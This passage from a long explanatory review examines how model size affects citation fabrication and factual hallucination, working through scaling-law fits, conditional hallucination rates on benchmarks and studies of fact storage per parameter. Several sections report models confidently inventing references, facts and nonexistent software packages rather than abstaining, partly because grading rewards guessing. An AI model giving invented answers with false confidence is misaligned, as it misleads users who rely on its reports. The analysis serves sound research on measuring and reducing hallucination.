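P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The constants make sense only if P is in billions, although the paper defines it simply as the parameter count. With the full count, even a 1-billion-parameter model would score above 0.999 on the rarest topic.

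For a 70-billion-parameter model on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and σ(0.34) is 0.58. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

| Parameters | Climate change (S = 1.2 million) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (S = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

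Most of the gain on the common topic, climate change, comes between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while most of the gain on the rare topic comes at larger sizes. By this formula, a model reaches a score of 0.5 at about 41 billion parameters on climate change and at about 1.1 trillion on the rare topic.

The two constants imply that doubling a model's size raises its predicted score by about as much as switching to a topic with ten times as many works.

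*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) also supports the effect of frequency. It tested GPT-4o on mental health topics and, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), found that the model fabricated 6 percent of its citations on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

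The law accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds another 18. Individual predictions are therefore rough. Among the highest third of predictions, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.20, so a model with a predicted score of 0.81 could easily score 0.6.

Smith and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because of a theory about how networks store facts. In this theory, a network represents more facts than it has independent directions, so the representations overlap and interfere. With N directions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so larger models have less interference. Facts that appear often in the training text have a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference.

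The researchers use this theory to motivate the formula and don't claim to have proved it. A simpler formula without the S shape fits the data almost as well (R² = 0.566), so the data give little reason to prefer the S-shaped curve.

### From templates to real papers

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. In the lowest, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in references on all 24 topics.

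In the middle regime, quality rises steadily with size. The Llama models show what changes:

| Size | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column, calculated from the other two, includes many references that get details of real papers wrong. In an example from Niimi, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", and credited it to Ian Goodfellow and several of his real co-authors. The model seems to have merged two of Goodfellow's well-known papers, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks", with the title of a survey.

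Distorted citations of real papers are more common than purely invented ones. Naser checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases. Of the citations that the matching program couldn't confirm, 58 percent closely resembled a real paper and another 31 percent looked like corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6 percent had no detectable resemblance to any indexed work.

Some details are much harder to recall than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked 108,000 references from nine models and found that author lists were wrong most often. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5 32B got the title right in 40 percent of them but the authors right in only 13 percent.

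Gains become small at the top of the range. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, although DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85. The relevance grades account for part of this apparent plateau. On authenticity alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.89.

Evidence for saturation is even weaker among the 16 dense models used to fit the law, where the highest average score was 0.70. The flat top of the curve therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

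### Larger models recall less-cited papers

If frequency in the training text determines what a model can recall, small models should recall mainly the most famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. Smith and colleagues tested this by looking up the citation count of each correctly recalled paper. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 589 for Hermes, a version of the 405B model with extra training.

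Across ten dense models, the median fell by a little over half for each tenfold increase in size. About a tenth of the papers had no confident match in OpenAlex. These were probably obscure, so the true medians are likely lower.

Each median pools all of a model's topics. Large models get more references right on narrow topics, where even the leading papers have few citations, so some of the fall in the median could come from the mix of topics. Comparing medians within each topic would show how much.

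Naser's results show why such comparisons need a fixed number of references. The two most accurate models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, also recalled the most cited papers, with medians of 1,036 and 1,133 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate, had a median of 362. But the two GPT-5 models listed only about half as many references as the others, and a model that lists fewer can leave out papers it recalls less reliably.

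Within each family, the larger model recalled papers that were slightly less famous. GPT-5 mini had a lower median than GPT-5 nano, and Llama 4 Maverick had a median of 630, compared with 675 for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

### Does the rare topic need 50 trillion parameters?

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Using their law, Smith and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to score 0.90 on the rare topic too.

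The published constants give a smaller number. A score of 0.90 requires the sum in brackets to equal ln 9, or 2.197, so

log₁₀ P = (2.197 + 5.19 − 0.692) / 1.48 = 4.52

which is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the most favorable unrounded constants would give only about 35 trillion.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the fit and to the grading. The constant for size, 1.48, has a standard error of 0.09. In a second analysis, the researchers gave credit simply for recalling the exact title of a real paper. This fitted the data just as well (R² = 0.604), with constants of 2.08, 0.52 and −6.05. These are the sizes needed for a score of 0.90:

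| Basis of the estimate | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Figure in the paper | about 50 trillion |
| Published constants | 33 trillion |
| Size constant one standard error lower | 66 trillion |
| Size constant one standard error higher | 18 trillion |
| Title-only grading | 4 trillion |

The constants of a fit tend to vary together, so the third and fourth rows are only a rough guide. The last row measures an easier task, since a real title with the wrong authors gets full credit. Even so, a change in grading that hardly affects the fit cuts the estimate by a factor of eight.

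The law also predicts DeepSeek V4 Pro's score poorly on the rare topic, giving 0.56 when the model scored 0.43. On climate change, its prediction of 0.91 is very close to the actual score. Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models generally fall below the curve for dense ones, so they expect the real requirement to exceed 50 trillion.

But the comparison depends on one request for ten references. OpenAlex lists only 32 works on the topic, so a model might reasonably suggest real papers about school dropout in general. If Kimi K2 judged those papers partly relevant, the tested model could not score above 0.5, even if it recalled them accurately.

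Kandpal and colleagues made a similarly fragile extrapolation earlier. They fitted a line to BLOOM's accuracy on questions about rare facts (R² = 0.98) and used it to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong specialized system. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters as an example, but a later section gives more than one quintillion, a thousand times as many. Both papers make a good case that recalling rare facts takes much larger models, but neither establishes how much larger.

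### Same size, different recall

Models of the same size can differ by more than the law predicts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. This gap of 0.27 exceeds the maximum of 0.23 that Smith and colleagues give in their text. It is also larger than the 0.22 to 0.24 by which a tenfold increase in size raised quality in three of the four families.

Training can also matter within a family. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36, not much more than Llama 3.1 8B.

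Comparing two sizes from the same generation removes some of these differences. Several studies did this, using different measures:

| Models | Measure | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Fully correct references (Chen and colleagues) | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Unconfirmed citations (Naser) | 49.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Quality (Smith and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
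| GPT-5 nano and mini | Unconfirmed citations (Naser) | 23.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 nano and mini | Quality (Smith and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The larger model did better every time. Naser's hallucination rates are probably too high, because a web search found that 8 of 75 unconfirmed citations were real, but the larger models also did better under a looser matching rule.

Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both use 17 billion active parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Maverick's advantage therefore fits Li's finding that total parameters predict recall better than active parameters.

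The number of references requested also affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 32B for five references instead of 15, the share that were fully correct rose from 8.0 to 10.5 percent. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. Smith's constants therefore apply to lists of ten, and asking for one or two references would probably give higher scores.

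The margins of error in Smith's paper are too narrow because its scores, like repeated replies about one person, are not independent. The fit uses 384 scores, but these come from only 16 models and 24 related topics, and two of the models are versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their standard errors as summaries of the fit, not as a basis for firm conclusions.

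A deeper limitation is that the researchers observed existing models, so some of the improvement that the law links to size may come from better training data. Separating the effects of size and data requires training models from scratch.

### From references to birth dates

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment with biographical facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with artificial biographies, much like those Zucchet and colleagues used. They varied model size and the share of biographies separately.

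With the mixture held fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts, but accuracy quickly rose past 60 percent above that size. Longer training barely helped the small models. One with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times, because biographies made up too small a share of its training text.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A small model improves its predictions most by learning patterns in web text, and only a larger one has capacity left that is better used to learn about individual people. The sudden jump is compatible with the gradual rise that Smith found. Real facts vary in frequency, so recall of each would jump at a different model size, and the average would rise smoothly.

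In a further experiment, the minimum frequency at which a model could learn a fact was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.152, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. In Smith's law, a tenfold increase in size makes up for a topic having about 1,650 times fewer works.

The two figures measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Gu and colleagues counted appearances of the same fact, while Smith counted works on a topic, and most new works add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The number of times a person appears in training text therefore can't simply replace S in Smith's formula.

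The general pattern seems to carry over to biographies. Gu and colleagues also found that larger models in three open families could answer PopQA questions about less popular subjects, although the rate of improvement differed between families. But Smith's constants have not been tested on birth dates or employers, and they are based on English requests with a single wording.

Another important difference is that Smith's models could pick the ten papers on a topic that they remembered best, whereas a tester who asks for a chemist's birth date chooses the chemist. Scores for references may therefore overstate how well a model would recall details about people it didn't choose.

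A failure to answer also doesn't prove that a model never learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave the model the text that precedes a fact on its Wikipedia page, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the missing detail. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two in each direction, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

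The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed the first test on 85 percent of facts, and the 27-billion version failed it on 23 percent. But the share of facts on which the model passed that test and failed the ordinary questions grew with size, reaching as much as 40 percent without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3 percent of those.

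The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Still, the results suggest that added size helps more with storing facts than with retrieving them. Calderon and Yona (2026) infer in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that future gains may come less from larger models than from better use of what models have already stored.

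Written reasoning can improve retrieval, but its effects vary. In models built to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. In Smith's test, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.29 to 0.21. A test of how size affects biographical recall therefore needs the same reasoning setting for every model.

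## Whether larger models invent less when they do not know

A larger model recalls more facts, so it has fewer occasions to guess, and that alone will usually lower its error rate. Whether it also guesses less often when it lacks a fact is a separate question. The formula given earlier for the error rate keeps the two apart:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

The second factor is the one that measures guessing. Here are two invented models:

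| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 60% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 75% |
| Error rate | 40% | 30% |

The large model gives fewer wrong answers, even though it guesses more readily when it doesn't know. To see how much each factor contributed, a tester can multiply the change in one by the average of the other:

effect of knowing more = −0.40 × 0.625 = −25 points

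effect of guessing more = 0.60 × 0.25 = +15 points

Here 0.625 is the average of the two conditional rates, and 0.60 is the average share of questions not answered correctly. The two effects add up to the 10-point drop in the error rate.

The two models fail on different sets of questions. The large model's failures are probably on more obscure questions, and a model may be more or less cautious about those than about others. The conditional rate is therefore an imperfect measure of a model's tendency to guess. Questions that neither model can answer, such as those about things that don't exist, give a fairer comparison.

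### AA-Omniscience by parameter count

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate on the original version of AA-Omniscience, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 ahead of smaller open models. But Llama 3.1 405B scored better overall than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate of 51 percent was among the lowest at the time.

Results from the same version in June 2026 show no steady trend either. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, reports a conditional rate of 28 percent for GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion). The post gives no reasoning settings for these figures. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, had a rate of 64 percent in the November test.

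The post takes such numbers as evidence against large models. A commenter on Hacker News objected that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5.2, had the highest rate of all. Both DeepSeek models guess at nearly everything they don't know, although one is more than four times as large as the other. That suggests the developer matters more here than the parameter count.

The same commenter compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8, whose size is undisclosed:

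| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | 36% | 19% |

GLM-5.2 is the more cautious of the two, but it gives slightly more wrong answers because it knows less.

A model that knows more can also give about as many false answers as one that knows less, if it guesses more often when it does not know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the Omniscience Index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Grok 4's accuracy was 39 percent, so Gemini 3 Pro's was about 53 percent. This puts Gemini 3 Pro's error rate at about 40 percent (53 − 13) and its conditional rate at about 85 percent (40 / 47). Grok 4's error rate was nearly the same, at 39 percent.

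### A small model with a rate of 8 percent

As mentioned earlier, the small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest conditional rates on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Here are its figures beside those of two much stronger models in late 2026:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | at least 45% | 4% | at most 2% |
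| LFM3-1.7B (setting not stated) | about 7% | 8% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and LFM3 come from Artificial Analysis, and the error rates are calculated. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Gemini's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45 percent of questions correctly, which gives the lower limit on its accuracy. LFM3's accuracy comes from *Introducing LFM3* (2026), by its maker, Liquid AI, and covers only the benchmark's public questions. Public and private questions give very similar results, with an average difference in net score of 0.2 points across 86 models.

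LFM3 has a much lower conditional rate than Claude Fable 5.2 because it gives a definite answer to only about one question in seven. About half of those answers are wrong, compared with about 13 percent for Fable 5.2. A definite answer from LFM3 is therefore much less reliable than one from Fable 5.2, despite LFM3's lower "hallucination rate". Gemini 4 Carbon does better on both measures, with at most about one in 20 of its definite answers wrong. Its results show that a model can recall many facts and still abstain when it should.

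Google's and Anthropic's models recall much more than LFM3, so they are almost certainly far larger. But neither company has disclosed their sizes, so the table can't show how the conditional rate changes with each doubling of size.

Liquid AI also published results for other small models. The conditional and error rates below are calculated from its figures for the public questions. Its table doesn't include the benchmark version or reasoning settings.

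| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 billion | 9.1% | 15.6% | 14% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8.8% | 46.3% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 billion | 15.7% | 86.4% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 9.8% | 27.9% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 billion | 13.2% | 47.4% | 41% |

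The conditional rate ranges from 7 to 86 percent with no clear relation to size. In the one pair from the same generation, Qwen3.5, the larger model guesses much less. Its accuracy is also slightly lower because it abstains more often. The 4B model gave a definite answer to about 88 percent of questions and was right on 18 percent of those, while the 9B model answered about 54 percent and was right on 24 percent. Some of the smaller model's extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

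Another pair of models shows almost no difference. On the original version, Artificial Analysis listed G9v3-3B at 12 percent and G9v3-39A5B at 13 percent, although the second has about 13 times as many total parameters, judging by the names. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B, with reasoning switched off, had the lowest rate on that list, at 1 percent.

### The right subject, the wrong details

A model can fail on a question about a painter because it cannot recall who the painter is, or because it can recall that but not the painter's date of birth. *KGHaluBench* measures these failures separately. Each question calls for an overview of about 200 words on a subject from Wikidata that includes three specified details, such as occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the overview with the subject's Wikipedia description. If the two are similar enough, the program checks the three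 details.

The researchers tested 25 models at their default settings, with ten runs of 150 questions each. They compared the average for five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with the average for the larger proprietary models:

| | 8 to 32 billion | Larger proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted overviews that failed the subject check | 54.8% | 11.9% |
| Details wrong or missing, once the subject was right | 51.5% | about 27% |

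Failures on the subject fell by more than three-quarters, but failures on details fell by only about half. About 40 percent of the larger models' overviews still contained exactly one failed detail, which is hard for readers to notice because the rest of the text gives them no reason for suspicion.

In the second row, the program counts an omitted detail as hallucinated, so a model that left out a birthplace it didn't know would get the same mark as one that invented it. The row also compares models on different subjects. A small model reaches the second check mostly with well-known subjects, while a large one also reaches it with obscure ones, whose details are harder. On the same subjects, the larger models' advantage would probably be greater. The comparisons are also between small open models and large closed ones, so they mix the effect of size with other differences between developers.

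### Four pairs from the same families

Comparing models from one family removes some of those differences. *KGHaluBench* also reports how often each model abstained, which makes it possible to apply the formula for the error rate to the first check. gpt-oss-20b, for example, abstained on 55.9 percent of questions and failed the subject check on 49.6 percent of the rest, which is 21.8 percent of all questions. Its conditional rate is then 21.8 / (21.8 + 55.9), or 28 percent. The same calculation for four pairs gives these results:

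| Model | Subject right | Subject wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 22% | 56% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 14% | 39% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 30% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 7% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 4% | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 22% | 0.4% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.3% | 97% |

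The larger model identified more subjects in every pair, but the conditional rate fell sharply for Llama, rose sharply for GPT-5 and hardly moved for the other two. Splitting the change in the error rate shows where the gains came from, in percentage points:

| Pair | Change in error rate | From knowing more | From guessing more or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | −7.9 | −6.8 | −1.1 |
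| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | −23.3 | −5.3 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 | +3.5 | −8.9 | +12.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 | −10.7 | −10.5 | −0.2 |

Higher factual recall lowered the error rate in all four families. Only the Llama pair improved mainly by guessing less. GPT-5 still gave more wrong answers than the smaller model in its family because it abstained much less often.

The GPT-5 result may be partly an artifact of the subject check, which relies on text similarity and agreed with human judgment only 79 percent of the time. If the check wrongly rejected some correct overviews, that would inflate the conditional rate most for models that rarely fail. If four of GPT-5's seven failures per 100 questions were checker mistakes, its conditional rate would be about 25 percent, still well above GPT-5 mini's 7 percent. Only the gpt-oss and Llama rows compare models with known parameter counts.

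Two known pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they don't isolate the effect of size, because Meta and OpenAI may well have post-trained the larger model in each pair differently from the smaller one.

### Requests that have no right answer

Requests about things that don't exist isolate the second factor, and the largest recent test of this kind comes from programming. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody could satisfy. Some asked for code using a software package that had never been published. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. The correct response was to point out the problem. The shares of responses with invented content were:

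| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible algorithms and contradictory demands | 84% | 32% |
| Nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 61% |

Larger models improved much more on the first type. A model can work out that a demand is contradictory, but not whether somebody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". That package doesn't exist, yet 16 of the 17 models wrote instructions for using it. They included the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion parameters), which also invented content for all 22 requests about nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

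A model can't deduce birth dates or package names, so the second row is the better guide to biographical recall, though the setting differs. A request for code presupposes that the package exists, and Dasu and colleagues found that phrasing a task as routine work rather than as a question raised the rate by 21 points. The two size groups also contain different model families and generations. In the one comparison within a family that Dasu and colleagues highlight, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b had the same overall rate, which matches their nearly equal conditional rates on overviews.

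The models in this test wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that had a solution, so they were not cautious in general. Refusals were much more common in HalluLens, but the figures given earlier for Llama 3.1 suggest a real improvement with size. The 405B version accepted about half as many invented things as the 8B version while declining fewer of the questions that had answers, so its advantage didn't come just from a general reluctance to answer.

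But testing models on invented things may make them look more cautious than they are about real people. In a side experiment with 350 short questions in *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained more on made-up artworks and research papers than on real but little-known ones. They suggest, much as Bang and colleagues did for moderately well-known places, that a real item leaves enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess. They also report that the earlier HALOGEN study found larger models generally did better when a request called for an answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse.

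### What small models did before they could invent

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), an older study, separates size from training data more cleanly than any of these comparisons. It used the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way. The researchers asked the models for lists longer than the number of true answers. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five.

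Small models tended to run out of facts and repeat themselves. Larger ones listed more correct answers but also filled more of the remaining places with new, false ones. When the subjects were made-up names, so that no answer could be correct, the share of invented answers was about 15 percent in models under a billion parameters and over 30 percent in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained.

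More training had the same effect as more parameters. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated facts after training on its first 2 to 4 billion tokens. As training continued, it gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

This is good evidence that size alone can increase invention, at least in models not trained to abstain. It is weaker evidence about the choice between guessing and admitting ignorance. A small Pythia model that wrote "blue" ten times did so because it couldn't produce a plausible alternative, not because it was avoiding a guess. Current models, including small ones, write fluently enough to invent a birth date, so the move from repetition to invention is largely limited to older models.

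The study included models with instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Most of them invented more than their untuned versions. Llama 3 70B was the exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject. Among the facts it did give, the share that were invented hardly changed.

### How far post-training can move the rate

Changes between one developer's releases are often larger than the differences between sizes. Liquid AI, whose models are all small, is a good example. According to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, its earlier LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking scored −83 on AA-Omniscience. This means that at least 83 percent of all its answers were wrong, so the conditional rate was at least that high. LFM3-1.7B, which is only slightly larger, has a rate of 8 percent. The two scores may come from different versions of the benchmark, but that could hardly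 explain a gap of 75 points.

thedailypac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026) reports a conditional rate of 37 percent for another Liquid AI model, compared with 93 percent for its predecessor. Liquid AI had added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and receives rewards for good responses. The reward was based on the model's average result over several attempts at a question, and was intended to make the model abstain when it couldn't answer reliably. This stage is probably the main reason for the drop, but the new model also had other extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the stage's effect.

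The conditional rate changed even more between Google's models, from about 85 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on the original benchmark to 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1. Google may have changed the size, the data and the post-training at once. But in the pairs above, the larger model had a higher rate in some cases and a lower rate in others, so a change like this is more likely to come from training the model to abstain.

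Post-training can also raise the rate. If OpenAI divided wrong answers by all questions in the PersonQA results given earlier, the conditional rate rose from 30 percent for o1 to 80 percent for o3. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller model of the same generation as o3, was 75 percent. The increase from o1 to o3 was thus ten times the difference between o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, and their sizes are undisclosed.

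A difference in recall also can't explain the gap on SimpleQA between o4-mini (99 percent) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (33 percent), since their accuracy was nearly equal.

### Reasoning and answer length

The clearest recent claim that larger models hallucinate less comes from the main HalluHard test. Fan and colleagues held conversations of three turns with each model about law, research, medicine and programming, and asked for a source for each factual claim. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, they counted whole responses that used nonexistent packages or functions. Without web search and at default reasoning settings, the rates were:

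| Subject | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medicine | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

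The averages fall steadily within each family, but most of the GPT-5 improvement is in law and programming. In medicine, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini. The developers haven't disclosed the size of any of these models.

More importantly, the test doesn't separate knowing more from guessing less. It measures the share of claims that fail, and a model can lower that share by knowing more sources or by leaving out claims it can't support. Larger models could therefore be just as likely to guess when they don't know and still produce the results in the table. The table does show that larger models still get most precise details wrong when a request pushes them to supply those details from memory.

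Reasoning complicates comparisons by size, because developers may use it differently in their large and small models. Allowing GPT-5 to reason lowered its average rate from 71.8 to 64.8 percent, a bigger improvement than going from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. The reasoning version of DeepSeek's V3.2 did no better than the ordinary one (76.8 against 75.8 percent). In the short-question experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

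Once a model is reasoning, more effort doesn't reliably help. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 77, 78 and 79 percent at its three highest effort settings. The net scores imply conditional rates of about 57, 59 and 57 percent, which are the same within rounding. With more effort, the model answers slightly more questions correctly, but it doesn't seem to change how it handles those it can't answer.

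Longer answers can hide an improvement or make one appear where there is none. In the legal conversations, 46.2 percent of the claims sampled from Claude Opus 4.5 were unsupported at low effort and 44.8 percent at high effort. But the researchers extracted 1,184 claims from the low-effort replies and 1,454 from the high-effort ones, so the number of unsupported claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651. A larger model that writes more could likewise have a lower share of false claims but more of them in total. Fan and colleagues limit this problem by sampling at most five claims from each reply, which keeps long replies from dominating the rate but does not show how many false claims the full replies contain.

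## Why models still invent facts as they grow

A larger model can store more facts, but there will always be some questions it can't answer correctly. Grading that rewards guessing is one reason models answer them anyway. Invented facts also depend on how much a model can store, what its training text contains, how well it retrieves what it has stored, and how it responds to a familiar name. Adding parameters helps with some of these causes much more than with others.

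### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with artificial biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's details at random, so they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A choice among D equally likely values holds log₂ D bits:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
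| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | Set by the employer | 0 |

Each person's details, excluding names and pronouns, amount to about 47 bits. The researchers trained models of many sizes on different numbers of people and found that, with enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, one person's details take up about 23 parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

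That rate requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Mixing the biographies with seven times as much useless text cut storage of the facts that appeared 100 times to a twentieth of that amount. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text limited the loss to half.

Two of their other results matter for comparing models by size. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge a model stored, but rounding to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A tester should therefore check that two models run at the same precision. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models with the same total parameters, although they used 8.8 percent of those parameters at a time. This fits the evidence from real models that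 total parameters predict recall better than active ones.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it held 11 bits and a sequence held 704. They measured memorization by calculating how many fewer bits they needed to encode the sequences when they used the trained model. As they added sequences, the amount memorized rose until it reached a ceiling.

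Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits is the better guide to factual recall because it is for facts that a model can give in answer to questions. The other figure is based on compression, and a model can help compress a random string without being able to answer a question about it.

Even 2 bits is probably far too high for birth dates in a commercial model, which also has to learn grammar, programming and much else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because structured knowledge crowds them out. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to ordinary text, they found that once a model's capacity was full, it began to learn general patterns at the expense of details from particular passages. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an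 estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Errors on facts that were in the training data

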